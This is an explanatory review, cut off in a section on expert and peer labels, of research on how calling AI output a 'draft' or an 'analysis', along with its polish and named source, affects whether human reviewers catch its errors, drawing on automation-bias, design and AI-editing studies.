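# Calling AI output a draft or an analysis: how the label affects whether people check it

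## What it means to call AI output a draft, and how checking is measured

Many workplaces now use AI systems to write text that a person must check before anyone relies on it, such as replies to patients, police reports, summaries of security alerts, and memos that recommend a decision. The employer or the software maker decides whether to present that text as a draft to correct or as a finished analysis to act on. Whether this choice affects how carefully people check is a question more about human behaviour than about AI, and some of the most useful evidence comes from studies of cockpits and control rooms that predate chatbots.

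Suppose an AI system writes a one-page memo advising a company to renew its contract with a parts supplier. The memo gives the supplier's rate of late deliveries as 4%, but the company's own delivery log shows 14%. One manager gets the memo under the heading "Draft for your review", and another gets the same text under the heading "Analysis". The manager with the draft might read more closely, open the log, query the figure, rewrite the recommendation or reject the memo. These are all verification behaviour, the things people do to check output. But she might also sign the memo unread, or strike out a correct sentence because she feels a reviewer ought to find something.

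Draft framing presents AI output as provisional work for the user to review and change, while analysis framing presents it as a finished finding, assessment or recommendation to use. Draft framing does not guarantee editing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people testing a generative AI system for problems had a tool that could draft their reports. They submitted 160 reports with the tool available, 150 of them unedited, and one participant said of working with the AI that "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". No group received the same text as a finished report, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the draft framing and how much to having ready-made text at all. Some of the drafts may also have needed no change.

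### The label, the polish, the source and the task

A clean test of the label would change only the label, but in ordinary products much else changes with it. A draft tends to appear as plain text in an editable box, from a writing tool the reader knows, with a request to fix it. An analysis tends to appear as a formatted document with charts, under the name of a specialised system or an expert team, above a button marked "Approve". If people miss more errors in the analysis, the label may have had no effect.

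At least four things have changed: the label itself, the visual finish, the source label (a statement of who or what produced the text), and the task. The visual finish includes what this field calls AI polish, which is the clean grammar, formatting and professional wording that AI gives a text whatever the quality of its content. The task can vary because the reader may have to edit the text, approve it or simply act on it.

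Calling a text a "draft" usually implies that the reader should correct it, and evidence from ordinary reading suggests that asking people to correct a text can reduce the influence of its errors even without the label. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, gave 28 students a 19-page story whose characters discussed sixteen everyday topics, half of them inaccurately (claiming, for instance, that seat belts do not save lives). The students then judged statements on those topics as true or false. They got 29% wrong where the story had been inaccurate and about 15% wrong where it had been accurate. Another 28 students read the same story with a pencil and an instruction to correct factual errors, and the gap shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 4. The difference between the two groups is statistically shaky because it held across the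 story's topics but not across readers. The study also measured what people believed afterwards, which is a somewhat indirect guide to whether they would have stopped a flawed memo from going out.

Eye movement data support the same conclusion. In an experiment in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, medical students reading for comprehension spent longer rereading inaccurate statements than accurate ones. When they skimmed, the difference was no longer reliable. A manager who has to approve six memos by noon is probably skimming them, however they are labeled.

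### Why a label might matter

The most obvious way a label could affect checking is by changing perceived finality, which is how finished a reader thinks a document is. Someone who assumes a memo has already been checked has less reason to check it again and less hope that a comment will change anything. In Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, an "Early Draft" status line paired with a request for feedback lowered perceived finality from 37% to 21%.

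Software designers have long relied on something similar. Miksovsky (2006), describing his own practice, drew early screens by hand in ink and kept them looking rough, because reviewers at that stage criticise freely and may ask for something completely different. This is one designer's experience, with no comparison group, but it suggests the label might also matter because people are reluctant to criticise finished work. Finished work looks hard to undo, and an objection to it can feel like an insult to whoever made it. This reluctance ought to be weaker with an AI-written memo, since no person spent hours writing it, but it would presumably return once a colleague forwarded the memo under their own name.

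Perceived authority is how competent and credible a reader takes the source or the document to be. "Analysis" sounds more expert than "draft", and people may defer to it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), an account of research on cockpit automation, gives as one reason people follow a wrong instruction that they treat the computer as an authority figure smarter than they are. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgment even where the algorithm does as well or better. An authoritative label could therefore make some readers trust AI output more and others trust it less.

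The label can also affect whose job the reader thinks the checking is. A reader who sees "Draft for your review" is being asked to check the output, while one who sees "Analysis" may assume that somebody already has. But because a draft normally has a later version, a busy reader may leave the errors for whoever handles that one. Telling people that checking is their job does not reliably make them do it. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance. The pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a similar result in hiring, where stressing to users that the final decision was theirs did not help.

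### Automation bias and the flight task

Well before anyone worried about AI memos, psychologists used the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. It leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong output that other available information contradicts, as when the manager renews the contract despite the delivery log open on her desk. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the memo leaves out that the supplier is close to bankruptcy and the manager never thinks to look.

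In a classic experiment from the late 1990s, reported to NASA in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students fly short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. Across eight flights, 100 events required a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. These students knew the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right.

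On six events the aid stayed silent. Students with no aid missed an average of 0.18 events and answered 97%, while students with the aid missed 2.44 and answered 59%. (The report's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which doesn't match its own averages. Aviation Today reports that the published version says 41% were missed, which does match.) On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it nearly four times out of six on average.

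These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so their errors did not come simply from overrating it. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

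Skitka then tried something close to a draft label. In a second experiment, half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, which changed neither kind of error. Training students that they *must* verify made no reliable difference either. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commissions from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omissions. These results are evidence against labels, though perhaps not strong evidence. The word appeared beside every instruction, right or wrong, while participants were busy piloting, and a manager reading a memo has more time to respond to a label. Some interventions are also stronger than a word on a screen, such as cognitive forcing functions, which are interface steps that make the user think before accepting an output.

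Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still gave more correct responses than those without it, about 89 against 84. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, about the European Union's AI Act, argues that each high-risk application needs a test of whether people can use good advice and ignore or correct poor advice. Both parts of the test matter, because a reviewer who rejected everything would avoid all the poor advice but make no use of the good advice.

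### Catching more errors, or just objecting more

Measuring appropriate reliance takes two numbers. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of real errors that reviewers catch. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that they wrongly object to or change. Calculating either requires knowing which items are wrong, so experimenters usually put mistakes into a text on purpose, called seeded errors. They also need correct items to measure false alarms. A study that plants two flaws in a proposal and only counts who mentions them measures the detection rate but not the false alarm rate.

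Signal detection theory, which studies how signals are distinguished from noise, combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In the simplest version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses for people working with decision aids, each claim in the memo gives the reader some amount of suspicion. Wrong claims cause more suspicion on average than right ones, but the amounts vary, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reader objects to a claim whenever suspicion passes a threshold.

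Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The response criterion is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reader who cannot tell correct output from incorrect output has a d′ of zero. The value of c is positive if the reader is reluctant to object and negative if the reader objects readily.

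In a hypothetical example, the memo's readers catch 60% of errors and wrongly object to 10% of correct claims when the heading is "Analysis". When the heading is "Draft for your review", they catch 75% of errors and wrongly object to about 19.5% of correct claims.

| Hypothetical case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Analysis" | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| "Draft for your review" | 75% | 19.5% | 1.53 | 0.09 |
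| Real improvement in checking | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |

For the "Analysis" readers, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. For the "Draft" readers, the two values are 0.67 and −0.86, which gives the same d′ but a lower c of 0.09. The "Draft" label made people object more often, but it didn't make them better at telling correct output from incorrect output. The rise from 60% to 75% would, on its own, have looked like an improvement.

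The draft label might still be worth using. If 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the label leads people to catch 15 more errors and raise about 85 more needless objections. It is therefore worthwhile when a missed error does more harm than roughly six needless objections. That seems clearly true for a drug dose, but probably not for the wording of a newsletter.

A label could also raise d′ itself if it got the manager to open the delivery log, because the manager needs the log to tell 4% from 14%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the general point that overseers depend on cues they can access and notice, and that gaps in attention, motivation or training hinder them. A label might improve attention and motivation, but it can't help a manager who has no access to the log.

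Shifts of this kind do appear in real data, at least when the reviewers are AI models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, with the disconfirming evidence always in view. They changed only how elaborately each recommendation described its own checking and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it was about. Pooled across the models, the hit rate rose only from 99.3% to 100%. In the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the description grew more detailed, while two of the five models hardly reacted. An experiment with only incorrect recommendations would have shown almost no effect. These results are not evidence about managers, and because the models caught nearly every error from the start, they had no room to show better detection.

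### Why edits, minutes and trust are poor substitutes

Workplaces seldom have an answer key, so researchers often count whatever the software records, such as the number of edits. Hazra and colleagues, for example, measure how far researchers relied on a supplied abstract by how much they changed it. This is a reasonable measure of how much of someone else's text people keep, but a poor guide to errors. Many of the changes people made to AI-written abstracts were stylistic, such as improving the flow between sentences. Draft reuse, the share of an AI draft that survives into the final document, has the same weakness, since it can be high either because the reader was careless or because the draft was good.

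People can make many edits to a text and still miss its factual errors. When Rapp and colleagues had students fact-check a story with eight planted inaccuracies, the students made an average of 17.25 edits each but substantively edited only 4.25 of the eight inaccuracies. Much of the rest was spelling, grammar and rewriting. This fits older research on proofreading, which, according to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, consistently finds that spelling mistakes are easier to catch than errors of meaning, because a spelling mistake sits inside one word, while noticing an error of meaning requires connecting several.

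Reading time is also an unreliable measure of checking, because people may read longer out of care or because the text is hard to follow. Atlassian found that reviewers spent 62% longer on an AI-polished proposal and flagged fewer of its flaws. Even a record of which evidence people opened can mislead. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students had to click to see each reading, so the log recorded exactly which ones they opened. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, eleven people followed it. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had just seen, and three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was far too low. The numbers are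 tiny, but all five would have counted as diligent checkers on any measure of clicks.

Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. In the same experiment, Manzey and colleagues let one group see the aid fail at the very start. The group's trust ratings fell, then gradually rose as the aid kept getting things right, but its checking did not decline to match. The group still opened about 97% of the readings it needed, against 92% in a group that had seen no early failure. With AI writing, people can instead rely on the output more than they say they do. Most participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) described the AI's text as an initial draft that they would refine in their own voice, but their finished work stayed anchored to it.

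Professional pilots have shown the widest gap between what people say about checking and what they do. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down based on the message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

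## Polished documents and the "Early Draft" label

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of a draft label, which would show everyone the same AI output, randomly label it a draft or an analysis for each reader, and count the errors each group caught. Experimenters have mostly tried other cues. Some of the earlier studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) gave readers sources, general disclaimers, or descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) mentions interfaces with warnings, displays of the model's reasoning, and sincere apologies. It describes research on why and how everyday users check AI output as very limited.

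Atlassian, which sells software for office teams, has come closest. Its research group, the Teamwork Lab, suspected that misspellings and other flaws lead people to read a document more carefully, and that AI removes this cue by polishing the text.

### A proposal with two planted flaws

The Teamwork Lab recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed 903 responses after filtering out suspicious ones. Each person reviewed a proposal for cutting the number of requests to an IT help desk, then answered questions about the proposal and the colleague who had supposedly sent it. The plan was to build a self-help hub where employees could solve their own problems. Its two deliberate flaws were that it included no way of getting employees to use the hub and that it measured success by website traffic instead of by a fall in help requests.

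The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions. The first was unpolished, the second was polished with AI, and the third had the same polish plus the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

| Measure | Polished, compared with unpolished | Polished with label and request |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the missing adoption plan | 22% less likely | No figure published |
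| Flagged the wrong success measure | 15% less likely | No figure published |
| Willing to give feedback | 18% less willing | Back to the unpolished level |
| Rated the proposal highly finished | 2.5 times as likely | 21%, against 37% without the label |
| Thought the author put in high effort | 1.7 times as likely | 69%, against 64% without the label |
| Time spent reviewing | 62% longer | No figure published |

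The drops in flagging appear to be relative, and Atlassian doesn't publish the rates behind them. If 60% of people with the unpolished version noticed the missing adoption plan, a 22% drop would leave about 47%. If only 20% noticed it, the drop would leave about 16%, and the larger problem would be that few people caught the flaw in any version.

### Does the label undo the effect of polish?

Atlassian says that the label and request together "almost entirely" negate the effect of polish. For perceived finality, this is roughly right. If polish made people 2.5 times as likely to call the proposal highly finished, and 37% of them did so, then about 15% of people with the unpolished version must have done so. The label brought the figure down to 21%, which closes almost three quarters of the gap. With about 300 people per version, a fall of 16 points is far too large to be chance. (Atlassian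 also suggests that the label raises perceived effort, but a rise from 64% to 69% could easily be chance in groups of this size.)

The claim has no published support for errors, which matter most. Atlassian gives no figures for how many people with the labelled version flagged either flaw, and its *AI research* page, which collects the company's studies, has no fuller account of the experiment. The evidence for the label is that people saw the proposal as less finished and were more willing to criticise it, but people who are willing to criticise a proposal can still miss its errors.

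Whether the label restored detection depends on why polish hid the flaws. If people stopped looking because the document seemed finished, a label that makes it seem unfinished should help. But the polished proposal also seems to have been harder to read. People read it 31% slower, which would add at most about 45% to the time needed for a text of the same length. Since reviewing took 62% longer, the polished version was probably wordier too, unless people spent the extra time writing their answers. Business language can hide a missing step, and the label doesn't make the prose clearer. If that happened here, the label may have restored only part of the lost detection.

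Both flaws were gaps in planning that a reader could find by thinking about the proposal, without opening another document. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about errors like the supplier's delivery rate. It also did not measure false alarms.

The label and the request for feedback appeared together, so the request alone may explain the renewed willingness to give feedback. Separating their effects would require one version with only the label and another with only the request. No version had a heading such as "Final" or "Analysis", so the comparison is between a draft label and no label. Everyone was asked to evaluate the proposal, so the experiment can't show whether a label would lead someone who meant only to use a document to check it.

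The result is also harder to interpret because the document supposedly came from a colleague, and people judge the sender by the document. In another experiment, Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, disclosing AI use lowered ratings of a peer even though the output was identical. "Early Draft" may work partly because readers infer that the colleague won't mind criticism. If so, the label might have less effect on text that comes straight from an AI tool.

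A smaller worry is that a language model coded the open-ended answers, presumably including which participants had flagged each flaw, and Atlassian reports no check against human coders. Random coding mistakes would tend to shrink the differences between versions. Mistakes would exaggerate the effect of polish only if the model missed more of the criticism from people who had read the polished version, perhaps because those readers worded it more vaguely.

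### Age and seniority

When documents were polished, flaw detection fell steeply among people under 30 and among entry-level employees, but did not change meaningfully among people aged 46 and over or among managers. Atlassian concludes that experience works as a "natural firewall". If the older group really had no drop, the drop among younger people must have been larger than the average drops of 22% and 15%.

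The company publishes no figures for these groups, and they may have been small. If the three age bands were equal in size, each version had about 100 readers per band. Comparing two groups of that size gives a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so a sizeable drop among older readers could go unnoticed. Age and seniority also tend to go together, so the results for age and seniority may reflect the same effect.

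Other evidence on experience is mixed. Hazra and colleagues found that researchers with doctorates edited AI-written abstracts substantially more than other researchers did, which fits Atlassian's account. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), only some business users recognised when an alternative method was better than the AI's, and whether they did was unrelated to their professional experience. The pilots who shut down an engine because of one false message were not novices. Experience probably helps most when the reader has seen that type of flaw before, and many managers will have seen a new internal website go unused.

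### Rough sketches and finished designs

The idea that roughness invites criticism comes from design. In 1992 the designer Yin Yin Wong described showing a polished working prototype to colleagues and clients. She wanted comments on how the system worked, but they commented on its colours and fonts, so she began turning her computer prototypes back into paper sketches.

Architects reported similar habits a few years later. In *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996) showed 54 architects and architecture students the same building as a precise computer plot, a shaded image and a computer-made "pencil" sketch. Among those who used design software, 53% said they would show a client the sketch as a first draft, and 8% said they would use it for a final presentation. Asked how they would make changes, 69% said they would draw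 directly on the sketch and 33% on the shaded image. The study recorded what people said they would do, and roughly one in three returned the questionnaire.

The best experiment of this kind, *Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation* (Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues, 2008), measured what people changed in five web form designs, each with 58 elements and 22 deliberate errors. The designs were shown at five levels of finish, from a hand drawing on paper to a computer version with straight lines, exact alignment and Times New Roman. Thirty students each worked on all five designs, one at each level. They had up to 12 minutes per design and were told to make as many changes as they wished. The students made steadily fewer changes as the finish increased, while their satisfaction with the designs rose.

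This experiment has an advantage over Atlassian's because the researchers varied the look of the designs without changing the wording. It also gives some reason to doubt that a request for feedback cancels the effect of polish, since Yeung and colleagues asked for changes at every level of finish and the students still changed the neater designs less. However, the students made their changes by hand with a pen or stylus. Handwritten corrections spoil a neat form more than they spoil a sketch, and this is less of a problem when people edit typed text.

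People may not notice that a document's polish is affecting them. Yeung and colleagues describe an earlier study by Plimmer and Apperley in which reviewers made significantly more substantive changes to informal designs but believed they had changed the formal ones more, because they had spent longer tidying them. A reviewer who spends ten minutes fixing the layout of an AI memo could easily make the same mistake.

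Walker and colleagues, whose work Yeung and colleagues also describe, compared rough and finished prototypes on paper and on screen and found no difference in how well people identified usability problems. Their participants had to find problems, whereas Yeung's students had to decide what to change. How finished something looks may therefore affect what people are willing to change more than what they notice, but two small bodies of work are too little evidence to settle this.

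Polish can even help people assess work. Designers interviewed for *Beyond Automation* (2025) thought that realistic AI-made prototypes led to more accurate feedback because clients could picture the product, though needless detail could also distract them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, an AI had to find the best price within a range but tested only one price. Eight of nine people noticed this when the answer set out the AI's steps in a structured format, compared with five of ten in a preliminary study without that format. The samples were small, and only four of nine noticed when the formatted answer also listed alternative methods. Still, "polish" covers both headings that show the steps of an argument and business language that obscures them.

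Leaving documents rough is not an attractive solution. Macomber and Yang (2011), in *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses*, collected 584 sets of rankings of drawings of a cube, a chair and a phone. The rough sketches had the lowest average rank every time, and people called them "rushed" and "messy". The study measured liking, not criticism, but it helps explain the appeal of a label, which lets the author keep the document polished.

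Generative AI has made polish a less reliable sign of effort. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) points out that older design research assumed a finished look took a lot of work to produce. When that was true, polish was a reasonable sign that somebody had spent time on the work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes the same argument about scientific papers, since AI can now write up a hasty study as confidently as a careful one. Atlassian's reviewers seem to have relied on the older assumption when they gave the polished proposal's author more credit for effort.

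### When the AI produces a finished-looking document

A document's polished look may also affect people who asked an AI for it and know how little time it took. One participant in *The GenUI Study* (2025), which looked at tools that generate screen designs, complained that the output had "too much 'doneness'" and that this led to using it unchanged.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks for signs of this on a much larger scale. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges between the user and Claude. An AI classifier marked whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use. In 1,209 conversations, Claude produced what the company calls artifacts, such as documents, code or interactive tools.

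Users in those conversations gave more direction. They were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5) and give examples (13.4). But they were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1). With samples this large, these drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

They are also somewhat surprising, because conversations in which users kept refining the work were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning as other conversations. Artifact conversations had more of this refining, by 9.7 points, so one would expect them to have more questioning too.

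Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as finished, but it also gives two other explanations. People may use artifacts for tasks where factual precision matters less, such as designing a screen. Or they may check the result where the company can't see it, by running the code, testing the app or sending the draft to a colleague. The second explanation is a serious possibility because code and documents are the kinds of output people use elsewhere. Another explanation for the largest drop is that a user who has spelled out the goal and format at the start has less missing context to point out later.

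The Index therefore shows that users visibly check output less when it looks finished, but not that the finished look causes this. It also did not vary any labels. Claude's users could regard the same document as a draft or as a final product, and the classifier could not distinguish between the two.

A larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is more reassuring about what people do with Claude's output in general. It used data from Anthropic on 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. People most often reworked the output substantially. They used it word for word less often as the stakes rose, from 21% of conversations about trivial, private tasks to 13% of those where a mistake could do severe or irreversible harm.

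Reworking rose from 46% at the lowest stakes to 60% at the second-highest level, then fell to 52% at the highest, where more users asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that this shift weakens oversight where it matters most, though asking for an explanation can be a way of checking. The study doesn't cover edits made after the conversation, and its categories depend on an AI classifier whose instructions the researchers tuned on only ten sample conversations per category scheme.

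In the same data, people handed over the most control when they wanted a finished document. Claude did the work with little or no human involvement in 59% of conversations about making presentation decks and 43% of those about making spreadsheets, compared with 18% overall. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which tend to have clear specifications and errors that are easy to fix. That may be true of a misaligned slide, but a wrong formula in a spreadsheet can be hard to spot and expensive.

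### Better drafts get less editing

A draft can also look finished because it is good. Hazra and colleagues found that researchers who did not know the source of an abstract thought the AI-written ones were closer to ready for submission and planned to change them less. Making fewer changes to a better draft is reasonable, but people may also check the whole text less carefully, including the few things that are still wrong.

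*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) examined how beginners edit AI drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Thirty beginners described short videos, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing an AI draft. Some drafts came from the bare instruction "describe the scene", and others from a system that used professional guidelines and information about the video. Both kinds appeared in the same editor as material to revise, so they differed in quality but were both presented as drafts.

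The beginners kept 93% of the better drafts and 67% of the weaker ones, as measured by a score combining wording, timing and playback. They spent about 14 minutes on a better draft and 31 on a weaker one. Most of the difference in editing came from deletions, which averaged 1.1 per session with the better drafts and 11.3 with the weaker ones, largely because the weaker drafts were repetitive. On these measures, the beginners responded sensibly to the quality of the drafts.

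The editors did worse with subtle errors in the better drafts. One draft for an origami video said to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a 90-degree turn, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. The draft for a neuroscience video put a circle around the wrong part of a neuron, and two of 15 editors revised the description. The editors had the video in front of them and knew their job was to improve the text, but nothing in the wording gave them reason to be suspicious, since "turn the paper 45 degrees" reads as smoothly as the correct instruction.

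Existing wording also influenced the changes people did make. One editor working on a clip from the film *Tangled* added a missing action but kept calling Rapunzel "the woman", as the weaker draft had. Another participant preferred to work without a draft because it biased what they noticed.

Results from one of the cooking videos suggest that a visibly poor draft is not safer, even if it might be expected to keep people alert. Both AI drafts left out a prominent on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the people who wrote their own description, 14 of 16 included it, compared with five of eight who edited the better draft and one of six who edited the weaker one. The groups are very small, but Do and colleagues point to how much else needed correcting in the weaker draft, whose editors were busy removing repetition and had no mention of baking powder to prompt them.

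## Labels that name AI, an expert or a peer as the source

The supplier memo might carry the line "Generated by AI", an analyst's name, or no source. None of these shows whether the memo is finished, so a source label affects checking mainly by changing how authoritative the memo seems. Researchers have tested source labels far more often than draft labels, and some experiments recorded what people did with a text as well as what they thought of it.

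### Editing abstracts with and without a named source

The most detailed record of this kind comes from Hazra and colleagues, who set up their abstract-editing experiment as a mock conference. They took 45 computer science papers published in 2024 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a new abstract (the summary at the top of a paper) for each. They gave 297 people with a background in computer science three abstracts each, along with extracts from the papers, and asked them to make the abstracts ready to submit. Some people edited the original human-written abstracts and others the AI-written ones. About half of each group learned whether a person or AI had written their abstracts.

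Everyone earned $15 for taking part. The researchers then picked one of each person's three abstracts at random and paid another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. Any of the abstracts could be picked, so people had reason to take care over all three. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the original.

Participants worked in an online editor that logged the time, position and content of every keystroke. The researchers disabled copying because people in pilot studies had pasted the text into other programs and edited it there. Their main measure was edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original abstract into the final one. Correcting the supplier memo's late-delivery rate from 4% to 14% would add one to this score, while swapping "circumvents" for "overcomes", as one participant did,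 adds several.

| Abstract to edit | Average edit distance | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source not disclosed | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source not disclosed | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When people did not know the source, they changed about 65 fewer characters (roughly ten words) in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and people who found an abstract readable edited it less. When people knew the source, the gap shrank to 37 characters and was no longer statistically significant, mostly because people edited the human abstracts less when they knew a human had written them. Hazra and colleagues interpret this as a social response, in which people hold back from rewriting a known author's work.

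The paper describes editing as "converging" once people know the source, but the evidence for this is thin. Disclosure reduced editing by about 62 characters for human text and 35 for AI text. The difference between those reductions, calculated from the published averages and spreads, has a margin of error of almost 80 characters either way, so disclosure may have affected both kinds of text equally. The drop for human text was only just significant (p = 0.045), and the test treated each person's three abstracts as unrelated. People who edit one abstract heavily presumably edit the others heavily too, so the evidence for that drop is weaker than the p-value suggests.

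For AI text, the drop from 245 to 211 could easily be due to chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that people edited AI abstracts more extensively when they knew the source, which is the opposite of what its own averages show. People who said they would use AI for writing edited less when they knew the text was AI-written, so an AI label may reassure some readers. Disclosure made little difference to people who would not use AI for writing.

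Participants' own accounts give a different impression. One of the six people interviewed afterwards, who had known the abstracts came from AI, said "I always have the habit of double-checking because LLMs hallucinate" (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots). This may be true, since a keystroke log would not record someone checking a sentence against the paper and rightly leaving it alone.

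The experiment can't show whether people checked the facts, because the researchers planted no errors. Most of the edits were stylistic, and disclosure alone made no reliable difference across 36 measures of writing style.

The reviewers' decisions do not fill this gap. They compared each edited abstract with the published one on a scale where 50 meant "equally good", and only a score above 50 counted as acceptance. Someone who received a published abstract and sensibly left it alone should have scored 50 and failed. Hazra and colleagues found that more heavily edited abstracts were more likely to win acceptance, but for the human-written ones the scoring partly guarantees this. The group with the highest acceptance rate, people editing AI text they knew to be AI text, also edited the least. (Its lead over the other AI group could be chance.)

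### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a task with a known right answer. They showed 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece a student's exercise that already had an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. A randomly assigned label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Megalokonomou says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that the team wanted to test the standard reassurance that a human will check the AI's work.

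A list beside the five-part exercise marked each part as correct or incorrect. Half the teachers saw four correct parts, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one correct part, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The researchers measured what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

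A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3 in either case. When the mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 under the colleague label and 1.59 under the AI label, so teachers removed about 54% of the error when they thought a colleague had made it and 47% when they thought an AI had. When the mark was too lenient, the gaps were 1.93 and 1.81, a difference that could easily be chance.

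For harsh marks, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label in a statistical model that adjusts for teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The model's margin of error runs from roughly 8% to 36%, so the effect is probably real but could be modest.

This measure avoids a problem with counting edits. Suppose three teachers see the harsh 5 and raise it to 7, 8 and 10. An edit-distance score would rank the third teacher highest for making the largest change, even though 10 is two points from the fair mark of 8 and the first teacher's 7 is only one point away.

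Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers defer to AI when it is harsh but not when it is lenient. But the AI label may just have made teachers a little stricter, perhaps because a colleague's mark put them in a more generous mood. Slightly lower marks would be further from 8 in the harsh case and closer to 2 in the lenient case, and the averages moved in those directions under the AI label. The experiment can't rule out this explanation. Because no teacher saw a mark that was already fair, it also can't show whether the AI label would have stopped needless changes.

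The paper's psychological explanation is harder to accept. It attributes much of the effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing the AI as more able, but it also reports that teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both cases. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying a mark they had already entered.

Oddly, the teachers thought less of the AI but left more of its harsh error uncorrected. Their comments don't explain this either. One teacher wrote that AI is fair and accurate in science subjects but not suited to grading the humanities, yet the effect appeared mainly among humanities teachers. The effect was also larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

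The result is more worrying because the checklist had already counted the correct answers. The teachers did not have to find the error, yet they still left about half of it in place. But nothing was at stake, since the work was a sample exercise and each completed survey earned a charity €0.50. Teachers might take more trouble with a real student's work.

### Expert and human labels

The grading experiment compared an AI with an ordinary colleague. A workplace could also attribute the same text to a more impressive source, such as a specialist team or a qualified adviser. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tested labels of this kind on 285 American adults.

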